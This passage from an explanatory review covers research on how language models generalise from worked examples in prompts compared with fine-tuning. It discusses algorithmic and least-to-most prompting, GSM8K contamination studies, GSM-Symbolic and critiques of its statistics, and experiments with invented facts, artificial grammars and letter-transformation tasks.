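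The prompt also avoids an operation that gets harder as the numbers get longer. In an ordinary layout, the model has to locate the third digit from the right, then the fourth, and so on. Zhou, Nova and colleagues instead had it copy the remaining digits at every step and always work on the last one, so each step of a long addition looks much like a step of a short one.

The same approach worked on three other tasks. For parity, the model determines whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The scores are in per cent, at the longest length tested:

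| Task | Length tested | Algorithmic prompt | Best available comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 19 digits | 90.5 | 9.5 |
| Subtraction | 14 digits | 65.6 | 16.7 |
| Multiplication | 7 digits | 79.7 | 5.5 |
| Parity | 20 items | 95.0 | 50.0 |

Codex had seen addition in training, so the prompt might only have brought out a method it had already learned. To test this, Zhou, Nova and colleagues put mistakes into the exemplars. Accuracy fell slightly when only a few of the steps were wrong, and to nearly zero when every step contained the same kind of mistake. The model was therefore following the procedure in the prompt even when it was wrong. In every addition the model got right, all the intermediate steps were right too.

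This is the opposite of what Stechly and colleagues found with wrong examples for coin flips and last letters. The amount of detail in the examples probably explains the difference. A loose example lets the model solve the problem in its own way, while a fully specified one controls each step. Algorithmic prompts therefore teach a procedure, while looser ones mainly elicit one the model already has, judging by whether the answer changes when the examples are changed.

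Algorithmic prompts are also narrow and long, and the lengths in the table were about the most that fitted into Codex's 8,000-token context. Adding the addition procedure to a prompt for word problems made the model worse at working out what to add. Giving each addition to a second copy of the model, with its own prompt, worked better. On a small set of word problems with large numbers, this raised overall accuracy from 27.4 to 55.8 per cent. The additions became almost perfect, but the share of problems that the first copy set up correctly fell from 70.6 to 57.7 per cent.

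### Breaking a long problem into short ones

Least-to-most prompting handles longer problems by dividing them up. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to split a problem into smaller ones, then had it solve them in order. They added each solution to the prompt for the next problem. To join the last letters of "think, machine, learning", the model first gets "ke" from "think, machine", then adds the "g" from "learning" to get "keg".

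They compared this with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, also on Codex. Both prompts used solved lists of two and three words. The scores are in per cent, with 500 lists at each length:

| Number of words | Answers only | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 84.2 | 94.0 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 69.2 | 88.4 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 50.2 | 83.0 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 76.4 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 31.8 | 74.0 |

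Giving the chain-of-thought prompt eight exemplars instead of two raised its score on 12 words only to 38.4 per cent, so the advantage of least-to-most prompting wasn't due only to a longer prompt. Least-to-most prompting rarely produced a wrong last letter. Most of its remaining errors were small slips in joining letters, such as dropping or doubling one, and in this experiment they did accumulate.

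The difference was even larger on SCAN, a dataset of commands such as "look thrice after jump" that the model must turn into a sequence of actions (jump, look, look, look). In the hardest version, the test sequences are longer than those in the training set. Least-to-most prompting solved 99.7 per cent of the test commands and chain-of-thought prompting 16.2 per cent, although both used the same 14 exemplars to show what the commands mean. Least-to-most prompting also used eight exemplars that showed how to split a command.

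SCAN had been public since 2018, so Codex's training data may have included some of it. But memory can't explain the gap between the two prompts, because the same model answered both. The exemplars were meant to cover every kind of command, so this tests whether the model can combine familiar parts rather than learn new ones.

A program outside the model sends the smaller problems one at a time and adds each answer to the next prompt. Even for a 12-word list, the model only has to add one letter at each step to an answer it already has, as the second exemplar demonstrates. Least-to-most prompting succeeds largely because it makes each step of a new problem resemble the examples.

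These results, along with those from algorithmic prompting, contradict any general claim that models can't apply a demonstrated procedure to longer problems. But they support Stechly and colleagues' more practical complaint that such prompts take a lot of human work and each one covers a narrow class of problems. If a person has to specify every step of an algorithm, it may be easier to write a program.

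### New school mathematics problems

Because GSM8K is public, a high score on it might come partly from memorization. Researchers can know exactly which problems are new only with models trained from scratch on artificial tasks. For ordinary models, they have to write new problems or alter old ones.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, from people who used no language models. The problems were meant to match GSM8K in difficulty. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems. When asked to pick out the one new problem in a group of five, people succeeded 22 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

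Each model's prompt included five worked examples from the GSM8K training set. Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8 per cent lower than on GSM8K, with the Phi and Mistral families showing the most consistent drops. Accuracy tended to drop more for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test problems, which suggests that these models had partly memorised the problems. The strongest models of the time, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, showed little or no drop.

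Even the models that had apparently memorised some of GSM8K could solve new problems. Phi-2, which has only 2.7 billion weights, lost 6 per cent but still solved more than half of GSM1k. Memorisation therefore raised some scores but doesn't explain most of the success. The worked examples alone don't explain it either, because all the models got the same five and their scores differed widely.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. It also made harder versions by adding one or two clauses. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour-long call costs $31. The first added clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24. The second takes 25 per cent off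 any bill over $10, which reduces it to $18.

All the models had eight worked exemplars from GSM8K. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0 | 74.0 | 57.4 | 35.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 81.1 | 72.4 |
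| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that language models imitate steps from their training data rather than reason formally. They point out that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original problems than on a typical set of altered ones, though often only slightly.

Some of the larger drops in the full table may be copying errors. The base version of Gemma 7B appears to fall from 50.0 to 25.6 per cent, but 25.6 is also the score listed for the instruction-tuned version, which started at 33.0. Several other pairs of models share scores in the same way.

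### Were the drops real?

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov used GSM-Symbolic as an example of weak statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues had compared scores on the altered problems with the score on the original problems as if the original score were exact, although it comes from only 100 problems. For a model that scores 87 per cent, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so a drop of 8 points is weaker evidence than it looks. In an appendix to a later version, Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their results would not be statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, which they don't share.

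Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models with a statistical method that does not count 50 versions of one problem as 50 independent problems. Only 8 changed significantly. They also found that the altered problems contain larger numbers on average, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the ranges similar. Allowing for this removed the significant effect in four of the eight models.

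The drop also depended on how the exemplars were written. Długosz and colleagues rewrote the eight worked solutions in four other ways, two in ordinary language and two as short Python programs. For five of the eight models, the drop was no longer significant with any of the four rewrites. A weakness that disappears when someone rewrites the examples is unlikely to be a basic inability to reason. But a test with only 100 original problems can easily miss a drop of a few points, so these results don't prove that the models do equally well on old and new versions.

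These criticisms apply to the new names and numbers but don't explain the much larger drops from extra clauses, such as Gemma 2's fall from 79.1 to 41.8 per cent. The weaker models lost far more than the stronger ones, though longer problems are harder for anyone. Prompting with examples that had one extra clause did not improve scores on problems with two. Fine-tuning a small model, Phi-3.5, on 10,000 problems with one extra clause slightly improved its score on new problems of that kind but lowered it on problems with two.

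### Irrelevant information

Accuracy fell most when Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that should make no difference to the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On such problems, o1-preview scored 77.4 per cent, GPT-4o 63.1 and Gemma 2 9B 22.3.

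Adding examples to the prompt mostly failed to fix this. Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, all without the irrelevant clause, so the model only had to repeat the steps with new numbers. Some weaker models improved a lot, but other models, including some that did better on ordinary problems, hardly changed. Eight solved problems that each contained an irrelevant clause, which the solution ignored, didn't help Llama 3 8B, and Phi-3 did slightly worse with them.

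The blog post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a March 2026 test of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original research took place, had not released the problems with irrelevant clauses, so the test used new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. The models' scores again fell sharply, but many of the added clauses could reasonably change the answer. In one, a reviewer reclassified three of a basketball player's three-pointers as two-pointers, which affects the player's total.

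GPT-5.5 then checked the 945 usable problems and classified only 117 of the added clauses as truly irrelevant. On those 117, the three models scored 0 to 2 points lower than without the clause, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The choice of problems, rather than progress since 2024, explains why the drop was so small, because the GPT-4o version tested was the one available when the original paper came out.

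The new test doesn't fully rule out reasoning errors by the models. A language model chose the 117 problems, and a clause that one model labels irrelevant is probably one that other models can ignore too. When Claude Opus 4.6 did the checking, it kept 36 per cent of the clauses instead of 12, so the two judges often disagreed, though the drops remained statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some of the original errors were also clear mistakes, such as leaving small kiwis out of a count of kiwis. The low scores from 2024 therefore probably reflect both real mistakes and reasonable readings of badly written questions, in unknown proportions.

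### Reasoning models without examples

OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview was the only model in the GSM-Symbolic table that did not lose accuracy as the problems got longer. It scored 92.7 per cent on problems with new names and numbers and 94.0 on those with two extra clauses, while GPT-4o fell from 94.9 to 88.0. Both models had the same eight exemplars, none of which contained the extra clauses, so the difference can't be due to the exemplars.

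Blocksworld gives a clearer case, because the prompt can leave out examples. Later in 2024, the *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* researchers gave o1-preview a standard set of Blocksworld problems with no examples, and it solved nearly all of them. It solved only about half when they replaced the names of the actions with unrelated words, and a much smaller share of problems that needed 20 or more moves. By comparison, GPT-4 had needed a detailed demonstration to solve even half of a simpler set.

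When a model solves a new problem with no worked examples in its prompt, the ability has to come from its training and from the computation it does while answering. For example, reinforcement learning made DeepSeek's R1-Zero much better at competition mathematics without any worked solutions, and its longer chains of thought let it do more computation for each answer.

The early experiments on length used models with little or no training of this kind, so they show how much a few examples could help those models, but not what later models can do with unfamiliar problems. The newer results don't show that models now learn more from examples. Reasoning models differ from their predecessors in both their training and the length of their chains, and comparing o1-preview with GPT-4o can't separate the two effects. Separating them would require testing a single trained model on the same new problems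 with different limits on how much it may write.

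## Do models generalise better from examples in the prompt or from training on them?

Models tend to generalise better from data in the prompt when they have to draw new conclusions from a set of facts, and better from training on the data when they have to pick up one pattern from many examples. How much a model can learn from a prompt also depends on its earlier training.

### What a fair comparison needs

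To compare prompting and fine-tuning fairly, researchers put a set of examples in the prompt of one copy of a model, fine-tune another copy on the same set, and give both copies the same test. If one copy gets more examples, a higher score may only mean that it had more information.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that many earlier comparisons broke this rule. Some that favoured fine-tuning used models of different sizes or unequal numbers of examples. Some that favoured prompting fine-tuned the model for only one to five passes through the data, which may have been too few. Public test questions are also a problem because a model may have seen them in its original training.

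Ghosh and colleagues matched the data but not the computing costs, which the two routes incur at different times.

### Drawing conclusions from facts

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts, so that it could not have learned them already. They fine-tuned the model on each set of facts or put the whole set in its prompt, except that for the largest sets the prompt held only a random eighth of the documents. They scored the model by which of several possible answers it gave the highest probability, so it could not write out its reasoning.

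| Test | Facts in the prompt | Fine-tuning on the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing facts about fictional celebrities | Nearly perfect | Near zero |
| Reversing comparisons: "femp are more dangerous than glon", so glon are less dangerous than femp | Better, by a smaller margin | Worse |
| Deduction: all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, so all troff are yomp | Much better | Somewhat above chance |
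| Reversing facts within a large, connected body of knowledge | Better | Somewhat above chance |
| Inferences about a category when the data give only one fact about it | Barely better | Poor |

In the celebrity test, the training data might identify Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". The model then had to pick the director's name from four options. The fine-tuned model scored near zero, although guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The training data also included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the model always preferred those names. The score therefore reflects a strong bias towards those names and doesn't prove that the facts were missing from the weights.

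Fine-tuning did better at reversals when the facts were related to one another. Lampinen and colleagues tested this by taking real facts about 110 categories of animals and objects and replacing the words with nonsense, such as "gruds" for dogs. They suggest that related facts can help a model reach the answer without reversing any sentence. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings may associate eagles with birds.

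The advantage of the prompt also depends on the wording and the model. When the facts were in the prompt, replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense words greatly lowered the score. On some tests, including deduction, a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

A model can memorise a fact and still fail to use it. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) describes models that learn which country Sydney is in but can't reliably name the capital of the country where Sydney is. Moving the memorised representation to another point in the network's computation improved the answers immediately, so the model had stored the fact but later steps could not use it. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that changing a model's internal state while it trains on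 a fact changes how it can retrieve that fact later.

### Learning an unfamiliar procedure

Lampinen and colleagues also tested a procedure, which is closer to the worked examples in a chain-of-thought prompt. They invented "derivatoids", which resemble derivatives in calculus but follow different rules. One rule turns sin into "meep", another turns b^x into x^b, and a third says how to handle products. Together they turn 35^x × sin(x) into

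sin(x) × 35^x + x^35 × meep(x)

The model saw only solved examples and had to work out the rules. With few examples, prompting generally did better. More examples steadily improved fine-tuning but made little difference to prompting. Both methods did about as well on new combinations of familiar rules as on combinations in the examples. These results are preliminary. The score measured how much the output overlapped with the right formula, so a wrong answer could still score well.

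### Adding the model's inferences to the training data

Fine-tuned models generalised better when Lampinen and colleagues first prompted a language model to draw inferences from the training data, then added those inferences to the training set. In one prompt, they gave the model a single sentence, such as "trillips are taller than zax", from which it could produce "zax are shorter than trillips". In another, they gave it the whole dataset and asked for all the consequences of one document.

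Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning on the factual tests, and often beat putting the original facts in the prompt. Like context distillation, the method trains into the model's weights something it can do with a prompt. The inferences add no outside facts, but generating them takes extra computation before training.

The method is useful in practice, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning alone enables a model to make the inferences. The single-sentence prompt included examples of reversals, so the enlarged dataset probably contained many of the reversed statements that the test covered.

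Lampinen and colleagues tried a different addition on derivatoids, putting a short description before each answer, such as "This looks like an exponential function multiplied by a trigonometric function". With eight training examples this improved the results, but putting the description after the answer did not. Wei and colleagues had similarly found no improvement when LaMDA wrote its reasoning after the answer. The benefit may therefore come more from what the model writes during the test than from a better understanding of the rules. Only descriptions generated by a program helped, not those written by a language model.

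### Learning a pattern from many strings

Ghosh and colleagues used artificial grammars to produce meaningless strings of symbols, such as digits. In one grammar, one unit can be 3 1 or 1 2 3, another can be 6 5 or 6 4 5, and other rules set the order of the units. They gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, between 1 and 1,024 strings from a grammar. The models either saw the strings in the prompt or trained on them for up to 50 passes, with no instructions in either case.

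Ghosh and colleagues tested whether the model ranked valid strings as more probable than strings with a single mistake. Their score is the chance that a random valid string ranks above a random invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The probability of a valid string alone isn't a fair score, because the two routes use different prompts and different weights.

Fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, brought every model above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, model families averaged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. These figures come from different amounts of data, but fine-tuning also did better in most models when both methods used the same strings, and its lead grew with the number of strings. Prompting came close to fine-tuning in three models with about 7 billion weights.

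Prompting was also more sensitive to the choice of symbols. Its scores were lowest when the same grammar used tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data. These tokens affected fine-tuning much less.

Ghosh and colleagues then changed between one and five rules of the grammar and tested the models on the resulting languages, without giving them any example strings from these. Models given examples of the original language in the prompt did about as well as models fine-tuned on them, and both did well only on the language closest to the original.

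### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies asked models to learn different things and tested them on different kinds of new problem.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Ghosh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Mostly separate facts | Many strings that follow the same rules |
| New problems | Conclusions that follow from the facts | More strings from the same grammar, or strings from a changed one |
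| Models | Mainly Gemini 1.5 Flash, with instruction training for the prompted tests | Open models without instruction training |
| Better route | The prompt, in most tests | Fine-tuning with the same grammar, and neither with a changed one |

Whether models generalise better from prompting or fine-tuning probably depends mostly on how the test differs from the examples. A reversed fact follows from the original, so a model that can make the inference needs only the original fact in its prompt. Strings that obey one grammar rule don't imply a changed rule, so a model couldn't have learned the new rule from them by either method. The tie between prompting and fine-tuning on the changed rule is therefore weak evidence about which method better helps a model infer what the data imply.

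The amount of data also has a different effect in each study. Every extra string is more evidence about the same grammar, and fine-tuning uses that evidence well, as it did with derivatoids. But repeating a fact in one direction doesn't supply the reverse, and each nonsense comparison already appeared ten times in that study's data.

Neither result applies to every task in ordinary language. When Ghosh and colleagues tested models on MNLI, a public set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning generalised better to a different set of questions than prompting did. They found signs that the models had already seen some of the data, so they trusted the results from the artificial grammars more.

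### Training on chains of letters

Training on written steps can also produce a very narrow skill. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch to transform strings of letters using two operations. One moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models learned to apply two operations in a row and write the result of each.

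Every output was right on the combinations used in training, but only 0.01 per cent were right on new combinations of the same two operations. One model, for example, had learned only to change the letters and then move the first one to the end. When asked to change the letters of HUSP twice, it should have written UHFC and then HUSP. It wrote UHFC correctly, but then moved the first letter to the end and answered HFCU.

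Even the 0.01 per cent seems to be luck. The two operations give the same result for 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings (ANAN is one of the 26). A model that always used the wrong second operation would still be right about 0.006 per cent of the time, which rounds to 0.01.

Conversely, one model got every answer right but every intermediate step wrong. It was trained to change the letters and move the first one in one order, then tested on the other order. It still used the order from training, which gives the same final answer.

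Models trained on four-letter strings scored 100 per cent on new four-letter strings but 0 per cent on strings of two, three, five or six letters. With chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy usually falls more gradually as problems get longer.

In a blog post, Goedecke objected that the task is computation and not reasoning, because it never requires a model to notice a wrong turn and try something else. He also argued that the models were too small to represent large language models. The later version of the paper partly answers the point about size. Zhao and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion weights from scratch, and fine-tuned two much larger models that had already been through general training. These are the percentages of outputs that were completely right:

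| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of problem as in training | 100 | 100 |
| New combination of familiar operations | 8.5 | 0.01 |
| One operation instead of two | 0 | 0 |
| Three operations instead of two | 0 | 0.3 |
| 5 per cent noise in the question | 32.3 | 10.0 |
| 30 per cent noise in the question | 1.1 | 0.2 |

Noise means adding, deleting or replacing tokens. Some of these changes alter the problem itself, for example by deleting one of the two operations, so the noise test partly repeats the test with fewer operations.

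The results from the larger models make it less likely that size explains the failures, but the objection about the task still stands. The fine-tuning was also unusually heavy and narrow, with 24,000 updates on 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples in one fixed format. The questions named the operations only by labels such as F1. The results therefore show how rigid such training can make a model, but not what the same model could do if a prompt explained the operations.

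Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, they argue,

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B × √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

where B is the largest possible error on one problem, n is the number of training examples and Δ measures how far the test problems differ from the training problems. This is an upper limit, so a large Δ allows a model to fail on unfamiliar problems but doesn't mean that it will.

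Adding a very small share of the new problems to the training data, about 0.015 per cent, was enough for a model to learn them quickly. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch because it extends the model's range only slightly. The quick learning might also mean that the model had already learned most of what it needed and lacked only a few examples of how to combine it.

### What earlier training lets a prompt do

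Learning from a prompt also has limits, which depend on how varied the model's training problems were. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tested this with mathematical functions in *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained small networks to read pairs of x and f(x) in the prompt and predict f(x) for a new x. One network trained on five kinds of wave, such as sin x and cos x. The other trained on four of these and on sums of sin x and sin 2x.

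They then gave both networks prompts with examples of other sums. After 31 to 40 examples, the average squared error on the six combinations that neither had trained on was 0.051 for the network trained only on single waves and 0.0017 for the other. Training on one kind of sum made other sums much easier to learn from a prompt. Llama 3 showed a similar pattern after fine-tuning on functions, despite its huge amount of earlier training.

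Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of this in a practical task, in which Llama 2 had to call software tools. They fine-tuned one copy on tasks that need a single tool and another on a mixture that included tasks needing several. The total number of training examples was the same. These are the scores in per cent on tasks with several tools, in combinations that were new to both copies:

| Training tasks | No examples in the prompt | 16 examples with several tools |
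|---|---|---|
| Single tool | 24.1 | 26.3 |
| Mixture | 29.0 | 32.0 |

Examples in the prompt didn't make up for the missing varied training, since the score with only the examples (26.3) was below the score with only the varied training (29.0). The examples added 3.0 points after the varied training (29.0 to 32.0) and 2.2 points without it (24.1 to 26.3), but that 0.8-point difference could easily be due to chance.

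Varied training data can also reduce performance on a specific task. In a translation experiment, a model trained on sentences that mixed English and German scored 23.1 on translating ordinary German into English, while a model trained on exactly that task scored 25.9. The scores measure overlap with a reference translation.

*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) separates knowing facts from being able to use them in response to examples. The task resembles reading "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon" and answering "Greece". The examples show that the question is about countries, but the answer has to come from the weights. A small transformer that had learned the facts from artificial text still scored near zero on such lists. After fine-tuning on lists that covered half of the subjects, it could also complete lists about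 the other half. It already knew the facts, so fine-tuning had taught it how to use the examples.

### Training a model with examples in its prompt

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at using examples. One remedy is to include examples in the training prompts. Instead of raising log p_θ(y | q) for each question q and answer y, training raises

log p_θ(y | C, q)

where C is a set of other solved examples. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) show that the choice of C largely determines whether the model learns the task in its weights, learns to use examples or learns to copy them. They tested four models with 1 to 8 billion weights, mainly on translation from English into four languages.

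| Examples shown in training | Test prompt has no similar example | Test prompt has a very similar example |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | Good results | Little benefit, and worse than ordinary fine-tuning |
| The most similar ones available | Often the weakest results | Good results, but more tendency to copy |
| A mixture | Competitive results | Among the best results |

Training does not reward the model for using the examples if they are always unrelated to the question. If they are always similar, the model can rely on them instead of learning the task, and it is not trained to tell useful examples from irrelevant ones. The mixture includes prompts with only random examples, only similar ones, or one similar example among random ones. Malu and colleagues also replaced some examples with a paraphrase of the question, paired with the correct answer, which taught the models to use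 a very close match when one was available.

Malu and colleagues measured copying by shuffling the answers in the prompt, so that even a paraphrase of the question had the wrong answer next to it. A model that matches questions should repeat the answer beside the paraphrase, while one that copies blindly may repeat any of the others. Models trained on the most similar examples copied blindly more. The researchers consider this an artificial stress test, since real prompts would rarely contain shuffled answers.

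The pattern varied somewhat by task. When models turned questions into database queries, training on similar examples did not hurt results on unfamiliar questions. The pool of examples was so small that the "most similar" ones were often not very similar, so models were accidentally trained on a mixture of similar and less similar examples. The best mixture for worked solutions is still unknown, because all the tasks had short inputs and at most five examples in the prompt, and none needed long reasoning.

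### A case where fine-tuning beat fifty examples

The forum experiment *Testing for parallel reasoning in LLMs* is a counterexample to the finding that prompting generalises better. GPT-3.5 had to follow a list from number to number without writing any steps. With 50 examples in the prompt, it was unreliable even at two moves on a list of six numbers. After fine-tuning on 900 examples, 100 for each length from two to ten moves, it could make up to six moves on a list of 30 numbers. Accuracy fell with each extra move, and at seven or more moves it was no better than guessing.

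Fine-tuning had the advantage of 18 times as many examples, partly because the model could take in only about 16,000 tokens at once. However, the comparison also favoured prompting, because the prompted model had the much shorter list. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can achieve more in practice when the context window is small, but not that a model learns more from the same data when fine-tuned on it.

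The fine-tuned model also lost little accuracy on lists of 50 numbers, so it hadn't just memorised lists of one size. This agrees with *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), which reports that transformers can learn efficient ways to follow a series of rearrangements, and that some of these methods generalise better than others. The limit of six moves suggests that the model had learned to make better use of its fixed number of layers but still needed written steps for longer problems.
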